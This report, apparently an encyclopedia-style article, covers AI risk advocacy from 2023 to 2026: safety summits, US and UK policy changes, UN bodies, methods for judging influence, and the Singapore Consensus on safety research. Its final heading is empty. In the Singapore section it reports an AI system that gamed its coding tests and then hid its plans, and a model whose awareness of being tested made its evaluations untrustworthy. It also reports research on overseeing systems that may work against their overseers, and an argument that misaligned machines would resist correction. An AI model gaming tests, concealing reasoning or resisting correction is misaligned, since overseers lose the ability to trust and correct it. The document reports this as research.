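# AI Risk Advocacy through Scientific Consensus and International Forums, 2025 to 2026

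## Why advocates turned to scientists' statements and the United Nations

AI risk advocates are researchers and non-profit groups who try to persuade governments and companies to guard against severe harm from advanced AI, mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. From 2023, a series of international summits that initially focused on AI safety was an obvious place for advocates to make their case. In 2025, a new administration in the United States put AI growth ahead of precaution, and the summits moved on to investment and access. Advocates then put more of their public effort into consensus statements, in which many experts set out what they jointly hold to be true or urgent; a call for "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI to prohibit under all circumstances; two new United Nations bodies; and the drafting of European rules.

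### The advocates and their fears

The best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Another advocate, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The organisations include the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit; CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety; and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

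At a meeting held alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2025, described in the Communications of the ACM article *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, Bengio warned that AI could concentrate power in very few hands, that criminals or hostile states could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation or chemical and biological weapons, and that it could develop beyond human control. Concern about the last danger sets the advocates apart from most other critics of the industry. They call it loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, constrain or stop an AI system. The usual suspected cause is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Russell has long argued that a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from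 reaching that goal.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, delegates of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named problems of control as one source, alongside deliberate misuse. Their promises were much milder. They would cooperate, support an international network of safety research, and "as appropriate act".

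At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed on a more detailed statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its examples of severe risks are a model that gives real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work with companies and academics to identify thresholds at which a model's risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

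Seoul also produced the most specific promises of the whole series, and they came from companies. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, of which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework was to work in steps:

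- The company assesses the risks of a model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and checks how close its models come.
- It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below the threshold, including security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
- If no safeguard suffices, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

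That final step is a remarkable commitment for a company to make. But the companies set their own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The agreement includes no penalties or inspectors. It is soft law, a term for declarations, codes and commitments that guide conduct without being legally binding. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

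France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and hosted it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists access to AI and narrowing digital divides first among its priorities. It omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. Signatories praised the two earlier summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments, but the only risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. France also announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

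A year later in New Delhi, the subject had almost disappeared. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) never mentions "safety" or "risk", but uses "voluntary" ten times. The participants came closest to Bletchley when they agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. The rest of the text covers access to computing, skills, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, the Khaleej Times reported in *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The declaration nevertheless had 91 endorsements by 24 February, according to the IANS report *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

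| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | Severe risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Possible catastrophic harm; problems of control |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Weapons; evasion of human oversight; thresholds to come |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed | None specific |
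| Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |

Judging by the table, the United States was only partly responsible for the summits' move away from safety. The Paris statement said little about severe risks, even though the United States refused to sign it. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. A British spokesperson, quoted by CSIS, said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The leaders' declaration of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) had already made innovation and inclusivity equal aims with safety before the American election. Hosts also had their own reasons for the change. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, attributes the move from safety to diffusion to a wish across much of the world to share in AI and a fear of being excluded. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, whereas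 Bletchley had been a closed meeting about risk. A government with few AI companies and little computing power may reasonably worry more about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it.

### The change in Washington and London

American policy changed faster than the summits did. On 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI (reproduced by the Benton Institute under the same title) and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).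 He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*) and warned foreign governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. The United States had become an opportunity-first government, one that puts AI growth and adoption ahead of precaution against severe risks.

Both countries had set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models, and both removed "safety" from their names in 2025, though the two cases differ.

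The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, and dropped bias and freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records that ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio leads. The government had therefore narrowed the institute's remit but kept much of what the advocates cared about most.

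The change went further in Washington, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Under the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still evaluate models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The plan does not list loss of control among these risks, and it gives CAISI a new duty to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An office that had grown out of the Bletchley process was thus assigned to oppose some of the international rules that advocates wanted. Testing continued, and the interagency taskforce that examines AI models for national security risks had grown to more than ten agencies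 by May 2026, according to an update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a page published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

Officials in both capitals kept studying dangerous capabilities, but advocates had lost a summit series where governments would discuss common international rules, as well as American sponsorship of those rules.

### How much of a shift it was

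The dates cast doubt on the simple account that advocates turned to the United Nations because they were rebuffed in Paris.

Most of the channels advocates used after Paris already existed and so cannot have been a response to Vance. The Future of Life Institute had gathered signatures for a pause in AI development in March 2023, before the first AI summit. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers endorsed the idea of a shared scientific assessment, welcoming an interim version of the report that Bengio leads and looking forward to the final one. UN member states agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and the signatories at the AI Action Summit in Paris repeated the promise. Researchers had also begun drafting the EU's rules for general-purpose AI in the autumn of 2024.

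Other efforts were newer, such as the call for red lines, which appeared in September 2025. Advocates kept attending the summits while adding other places to speak, as shown by AI Safety Connect, a series of meetings for governments, laboratories and non-profits. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, two co-founders of The Future Society, held the first meeting alongside the Paris summit, so they must have planned it before they could know how the summit would go. They held the second at the UN General Assembly that September, where Bengio gave his warning, and the third at the Delhi summit. Bengio also presented the new edition of the safety report in Delhi, and according to Brookings, The Future Society was among the groups that led discussions on safety and evaluation there.

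The evidence therefore supports the word "shift" only in a weak sense. Older projects came to matter more as the summits offered less, and a few new projects began. Showing that the groups moved staff and money from national lobbying to international work would require their budgets and strategy papers, because a calendar of events is not enough.

Advocates also gave positive reasons for turning to scientists and the United Nations. At a session in Delhi, which Digital Watch transcribed in *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that businesses and governments have conflicting interests and that the role of science is to provide "a shared understanding as a basis for those political discussions". He admitted that AI researchers disagree among themselves about what to expect, a difficulty climate scientists face less often. A good synthesis, he said, shows where the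 evidence is strong and where there are only clues, and policymakers should pay attention to clues when the possible harm is catastrophic. He compared these clues to climate tipping points, which nobody can prove in advance from past data. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a more practical argument at the same session. He said that without a common baseline, regions will write incompatible rules and technical standards, which raises costs and weakens safety.

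Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the New York meeting that "certain systems should not be built or deployed," according to Communications of the ACM. He cited nuclear technology as proof that diplomacy can prevent the worst outcomes, and said scientists must share what they know while politicians agree on the limits.

Bengio's and Aguirre's arguments are independent, because someone can want a neutral account of the evidence and still doubt that any particular system should be banned. Both arguments would hold under any US president, which is a reason not to read them as a reaction to events in the White House. Both leave open how a shared understanding or an agreed limit would become binding.

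### What the United Nations can require

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind them, except on internal matters such as contributions to the UN budget. The Assembly can, however, create bodies. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence but may not prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that first took place in Geneva in July 2026.

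The Security Council can issue decisions that every member state must carry out. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Nearly all the leading frontier AI developers are based in the United States and China, so the Council cannot restrain those companies if their own governments object.

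Treaties bind only the states that join them, and most let members leave. At the Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, even as his government endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings took the endorsement as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation. That is a fair reading, but the declaration contained no obligations, so endorsing it required little of the United States.

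No UN organ could force an American company to change a model against the US government's wishes, but the UN could bring advocates attention from the press, officials or the public. Advocates hoped this attention would lead governments or companies to make changes they would otherwise have made later or not at all. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are headquartered, and a voluntary Code of Practice shows them how they can comply. This gave the researchers who helped write the Code a way to influence American developers without the US government's agreement.

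## How to tell influence from attention

Advocates who take their case to the press or the United Nations can easily show that people noticed, but it is much harder to show that anyone acted differently as a result. Visibility is attention from the press, officials or the public, whether or not anything else changes. Leverage is a change in what a government or company decides or does that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the advocates' work. Visibility sometimes leads to leverage, but advocates can also gain leverage with almost no visibility, for instance when a researcher suggests a clause to an official who is drafting a rule.

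### The six steps of influence

Six steps describe how far an advocate's message has got. Each leaves its own kind of evidence, and each kind can mislead.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Counts of press articles; citations in policy documents | Coverage of the whole subject may have grown |
| Place on the agenda | An agenda item, a hearing, a request for a report | Officials may have planned it already |
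| Wording taken up | Matching phrases in speeches and drafts | Both texts may borrow from a third |
| Public commitment | Signatures, votes, published pledges | The pledge may restate what the signatory already does |
| Legally binding rule | Legal text with duties and penalties | Nobody may enforce it |
| Changed conduct | Observed behaviour, such as a new test or a delayed release | Commercial reasons may explain it |

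A campaign can skip steps on the scale. A company may change its testing without any law, and a government may sign a pledge that uses none of the wording of the letter that prompted it. Reaching a high step doesn't prove that advocates had influence, because a parliament might have passed the same law without them. An agenda item is near the bottom of the scale, but it shows a little influence if no diplomat would have proposed it without the advocates.

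The raw number of articles about AI is a poor measure of attention. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, coverage grew so much that almost any topic near AI would have gained space, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). The share of coverage each topic receives is more informative. Warnings of extinction were prominent in 2023, but they did not dominate the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a comparison of news coverage in six regions, found existential risks in 6.7% of the North American sample and 9.0% of the European one, while societal risks came to 50.9% in North America. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased more from January 2023 than articles about long-term ones, and that most articles made no central argument about risk.

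Citations in policy documents are a narrower measure. The data usually come from Overton, a database of documents from governments, think tanks, non-profits and international organisations. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) estimates that these documents cite about 5% of the papers that are indexed in Scopus and have a digital identifier. Being cited is therefore uncommon, but the citation may not come from anyone in power. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) treats citations as a sign of attention from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents". Because Overton covers non-profits, an advocacy group can raise its allies' citation counts by citing their research.

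In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) checked the Overton database against British peer reviewers' judgements of research impact, among other things. They concluded that it holds enough links to support impact assessment in some fields, such as health, economics, social care and the environment, but they don't name AI safety as one of them. Adie works for Overton, the company that runs the database.

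### Causes and coincidences

Knowing whether advocates caused a decision requires knowing what the government would have done without them, which nobody can observe. This counterfactual problem affects every claim of influence.

Comparisons can partly separate influence from attention. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) describes two kinds in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and international policy. Researchers can compare policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, or compare countries where an expert group was active with countries where it was not. Neither works well for an open letter about AI. The letter reaches every capital on the same day, so there is no country without it to use for comparison. ChatGPT also reached every capital on the same day, so it could account for a change in policymakers' beliefs over time.

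Process tracing is the alternative. An investigator follows documents, dates and people from the supposed cause to the result, and checks rival explanations along the way. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recommends it, together with case studies and interviews, for isolating what experts contributed once the political context is clear. Four things matter most:

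- **Dates.** The supposed cause must come before the decision, and also before officials began to plan it.
- **Drafts.** Successive versions of a text show when a phrase went in and sometimes who proposed it. An unusual phrase is much better evidence than a common one like "trustworthy AI".
- **Intermediaries.** Somebody has to have carried the idea, such as an adviser, a drafter or a minister who met the scientists.
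- **Rival causes.** An election, a scandal, a new product or industry lobbying may explain the decision equally well.

These checks differ in strength. Dates can disprove a claim of influence, but matching dates barely support it, because many other things happened in the same month. An official's note crediting the letter would be close to proof, but officials seldom write such notes, so the lack of one proves little.

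Even a direct quotation may not show that experts influenced a policy. Haas warns that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen for political reasons, and can blame the experts if it fails.

### Four theories of outside influence

Theories help an investigator decide where to look. Haas's theory starts with officials who face a complex technical problem and may not know what their own country's interest is, especially after a crisis has upset old habits. They turn to what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. The experts explain causes and effects, which rules out some options. Some take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis.

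The conditions for expert influence are demanding. Haas writes that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps. Cross summarises later research suggesting that experts persuade more easily when they can reach top decision-makers, have respected quantitative data, and join a debate before governments settle its terms. Cross also hypothesises that a cohesive group persuades better than a divided one. Critics of the theory reply that scholars take experts' access to power for granted, and that the experts may be serving their own careers or countries.

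AI meets only some of these conditions. Officials in 2023 were uncertain, and ChatGPT had shocked them. But AI researchers disagree about what to expect, as Bengio has acknowledged, and they have no agreed measurement of how likely loss of control is.

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how critics respond when their own government refuses to listen. They turn to foreign governments, international organisations and like-minded groups abroad, which then press the government from outside. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. It works best when outsiders can withhold something the government wants, such as aid, trade or a good reputation, and when the harm is bodily and easy to trace to someone responsible. Unlike torture, a future loss of control over AI fits this description badly, and the United States depends less than most countries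 on foreign approval. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the opposite route, in which international groups that are blocked in an international forum turn to local campaigning before returning to the forum.

Sikkink also worked with Martha Finnemore on how a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, spreads among states. In *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), they argue that committed individuals, usually backed by an organisation, first persuade a few governments. If enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Eventually people stop debating the norm. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls Convention, and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

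A norm rarely tips before a third of all states have adopted it, which today would mean about 65 of the UN's 193 members. It also matters which states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For limits on frontier AI, the critical states are surely the United States and China. Many norms never tip, and Finnemore and Sikkink say nobody can predict exactly how many states it takes.

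A useful sign of early influence is that governments start making excuses. When American officials explained why they still needed landmines in South Korea, they showed that they recognised the emerging norm against landmines, even though they kept the mines. An investigator who looked only for changed conduct would have missed this.

Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, study how scientific information reaches officials. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists communicate the danger of eruptions, restates their result, which rests on more than 30 case studies. Information has to be credible, meaning scientifically sound; salient, meaning relevant to the people who must decide; and legitimate, meaning that they accept the process behind it as fair. A companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy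 and Boundaries*, examines trade-offs among the three. For example, a few eminent scientists might write a credible report quickly, but governments that had no part in writing it might reject it. Including every region could take so long that the report arrives after the decision.

### A worked example: the extinction statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the signatories' motives, the institute had personally approached leading researchers weeks earlier, and their signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. The study calls the public reaction "explosive". But the request was specific enough for anyone to check whether laboratories had complied, and six months later Axios'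 *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) noted that none had paused.

The second text asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a single 22-word sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The statement got the attention its organisers said they wanted. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, they hoped to bring extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people consider acceptable to discuss.

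They also got their wording taken up, and the timing, exact match and attribution make the evidence about as strong as process tracing can provide. On 13 September, fifteen weeks after the release, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the entire sentence to the European Parliament in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts".

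The evidence that the statement influenced the agenda is weaker. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that in the same speech von der Leyen called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. But the statement proposed no such panel, and France and Canada had put forward a similar idea in 2018. Von der Leyen may have used the statement to support a plan her advisers already liked. Only their drafts or testimony could settle this.

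The more ambitious claim, that the statement led to the Bletchley summit, is hard to establish from timing alone. The British government announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, three of the statement's most prominent signatories, on 24 May. The government's account of that meeting lists existential threats among the topics.

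The summit's vocabulary does not show the statement's influence either. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said the event was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", a term Axios traced to its use by OpenAI, Meta and regulators. The declaration governments agreed at Bletchley mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction. The statement may well have made a summit easier to justify, but the record does not prove that it led to the summit or to any commitment made there.

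There is even less evidence that the statement influenced the last two steps, law and conduct. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before the statement, so the statement cannot be the reason the law exists. It might have affected the later provisions on general-purpose models, but showing that would require evidence from the negotiators' drafts. The signatories' companies kept building more capable models, but the statement named no action, so nobody can say whether the signatories honoured it.

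Advocates usually give too little weight to a rival explanation, that AI companies promoted existential risk to distract policymakers from the harm their products already do. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, noting that an American government document of 2016 and a Commission document of 2021 did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. Critics made similar complaints about both public statements at the time. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and others observed that some signatories ran companies that could have paused.

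Official language did change, but the timing fits both explanations because scientists and executives signed the same sentence. Their joint signatures probably made the sentence more newsworthy. They also reduced its legitimacy, in Cash's terms, among people who distrusted the industry.

### What surveys can measure

A letter might also work through public opinion. On 2 and 3 June 2023, soon after the statement came out, the research group Rethink Priorities polled American adults online; *Measuring the Machine* gives the sample as 2,407. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Many of those who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. *Measuring the Machine* describes the 59% as support for "the Pause letters", but the poll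 covered only the extinction statement.

Survey respondents' agreement with scientists doesn't show that the scientists changed their minds, because they may have held these views before any scientist signed anything. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about a pause and about extinction risk on 14 April, but seven weeks of heavy AI news separate that poll from the later one, so a change between them could have many causes.

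The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, used a design better suited to the question. Its study *AI x-risk in the news* asked participants to rate their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 to 10, showed them a media item, and asked again. A companion study, *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, measured support for a six-month pause in the same way. Because the same people answer twice, a change in their answers is some evidence of the item's effect. But participants see the item because researchers show it to them, and they can often guess the answer the researchers hope for. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a letter that most people see only as a headline, if at all.

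Even a lasting change of opinion might not put pressure on a government. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction, including the widely publicised statement of 2023, is a poor way to build the civil society movement that could demand action. On that view, a person can agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without ever writing to a legislator about it.

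## The Singapore Consensus on safety research

On 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, the government of Singapore gathered more than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result twelve days later as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The Consensus lists many open technical problems and briefly explains why each one matters, unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which was one sentence long.

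### Who took part, and on what terms

Singapore timed the meeting to coincide with a leading machine-learning conference that brought some 8,500 people to the city. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), the country's digital minister said that important research often fails to reach the policy discussions where it is most needed, and that she hoped the meeting would connect the two.

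The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials from the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes also contributed. The list includes no US federal agency.

An eight-person planning committee wrote the first draft. Its members included Bengio, Russell, two professors from Tsinghua, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas from companies, academics and government bodies. Every participant received the draft, and the committee revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments. Song and colleagues describe no vote and no rule for deciding when a point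 had enough support to be included.

Nobody signed the Singapore Consensus. Its contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", so OpenAI is not committed to anything by having an employee on the list. By contrast, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 were accepted by the companies themselves.

Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", which he thought the Singapore meeting had corrected. But the agreement in Singapore was on a narrower question than the one governments had failed to settle. The Consensus leaves out policy research altogether, and it is much easier to agree that a problem deserves study than to agree on its answer. Song and colleagues record a lack of consensus on loss of control. They quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control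 implausible within the next several years while others consider it likely.

### The three research areas

Song and colleagues sort the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One open problem is how to let outsiders test a model without either side having to trust the other. The tester needs close access to the model, but the developer worries that the weights will be stolen. A developer who knows the test questions can also prepare the model to pass them. Song and colleagues want arrangements in which the tester never gets direct access to the weights and the developer never learns exactly which tests the tester ran. They consider this technically possible. The remaining work is to determine how much access each kind of test requires and to build the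 infrastructure.

Building trustworthy systems starts with specification, which means stating exactly how a system should behave. This is difficult because a system may satisfy the literal instruction but miss its purpose, a failure called reward hacking. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that searched for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. One line of research therefore has the system treat the user's goal as uncertain and keep trying to infer it.

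Control covers monitoring and intervention after a system is in use. The hardest case is overseeing a system that is more capable than its overseers and may be working against them. Researchers have tried giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and having two strong systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot the flaws. Song and colleagues suggest combining several such methods and estimating the probability that the combination works, as one MIT group has begun to do.

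Tegmark belongs to that group, and Bengio proposed another of the recommended approaches to control, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would block an agent's unsafe actions. Leading researchers can be expected to include their own work in such a list. But without a stated method for choosing priorities, a reader can't tell how much of the list reflects wide agreement and how much reflects who wrote it.

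### Can rivals share safety research?

The most original part of the Consensus is its argument that competing companies, and competing countries, should do some of this work together. The Consensus calls these topics "areas of mutual interest" and credits the idea to Ben Bucknall and colleagues' paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

The argument has two premises. The first is that some safety results give the developer that holds them almost no competitive advantage. The second is that an AI accident or a successful attack harms everyone, including the responsible company's competitors, because models and their effects cross borders and a scandal anywhere can turn the public against the technology. If both premises hold, a developer that shares such results gains safety and loses almost no advantage. The argument's example is Boeing and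 Airbus, which compete for the same airlines but cooperate on safety information and standards.

The argument is strongest for information about failures. If a company discovers that a new kind of model can help criminals cause harm on a global scale, it has good reason to warn its rivals, because a rival's careless release would endanger the company too. Song and colleagues make similar arguments for shared records of serious incidents and shared risk thresholds.

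It works much less well elsewhere, and some of the difficulties are visible in the Consensus itself.

To learn whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, a tester has to get the best possible performance out of it, and a technique for doing that also makes the model more dangerous. Song and colleagues concede that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

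Reliability is a bigger problem because it is worth so much money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. The paper presents these worries as a reason to invest in safety. They are equally a reason for a company to keep its safety results to itself, since whoever makes agents reliable first will win the customers.

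The rivals' interests are directly opposed on some topics. The 2025 edition lists research on preventing unwanted distillation, in which one developer trains a model to imitate another's. A company in the lead would like this protection against companies trying to catch up.

Secrecy also limits cooperation, because proving that a model is safe may require showing how it was built. Bengio and colleagues exclude "areas of sensitive intellectual property" from their claim. Both editions propose technical solutions, such as mechanisms in computer chips that could show whether a developer is keeping a promise without exposing its secrets. Song and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to make these mechanisms work.

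Even where every condition holds, the argument shows only that sharing a result is harmless, not who will pay to produce it. If everyone benefits from a shared test, each developer would prefer that someone else create it. Aviation partly avoids this problem because governments have treaty duties to investigate accidents and regulators can ground aircraft. No equivalent international system covers developers of frontier models.

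### The 2026 edition

The scientists met in Singapore again on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published the new edition in July.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 members, 2 of them at Chinese institutions | 14 members, 5 of them at Chinese institutions |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
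| AI agents | Discussed within the research areas | Also a companion report with ten principles |
| Link to policy | None | A guide that sorts the research into seven policy areas |

The largest change is that Bengio and colleagues now expect less from prevention. In 2025, societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and attacks, was a short subsection at the end of the part on control. It is now a main area because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention alone is insufficient. New AI tools increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate they cite. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards, were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed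 models.

Test results had also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Managing this "evaluation awareness" is now a research priority.

The companion report is more practical. It sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), traceable identity and interruptibility. For each principle, it describes technical practices from industry and existing rules or guidance from jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. According to the report, some of the principles, especially those for many agents working together, still lack mature methods.

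The new edition removed less than it added. Metrology, the science of measurement, no longer has its own section, and the assessment of dangerous capabilities is now part of a broader section on evaluation. A more telling cut is in the section on loss of control, which no longer includes the passage on experts' disagreement about its likelihood or the quotation from the 2023 extinction statement. Bengio and colleagues still write that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and that assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

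All eight members of the original committee stayed. The six newcomers included Turing Award winner Andrew Yao; Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers. An official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which ran the secretariat, also joined. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group are listed as contributors for the first time, as are an Indian ministry and the UN Development Programme. xAI is no longer represented. Its one contributor in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, is now listed under the Center for AI Safety. As in 2025, the list includes no US federal agency.

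### Singapore as host

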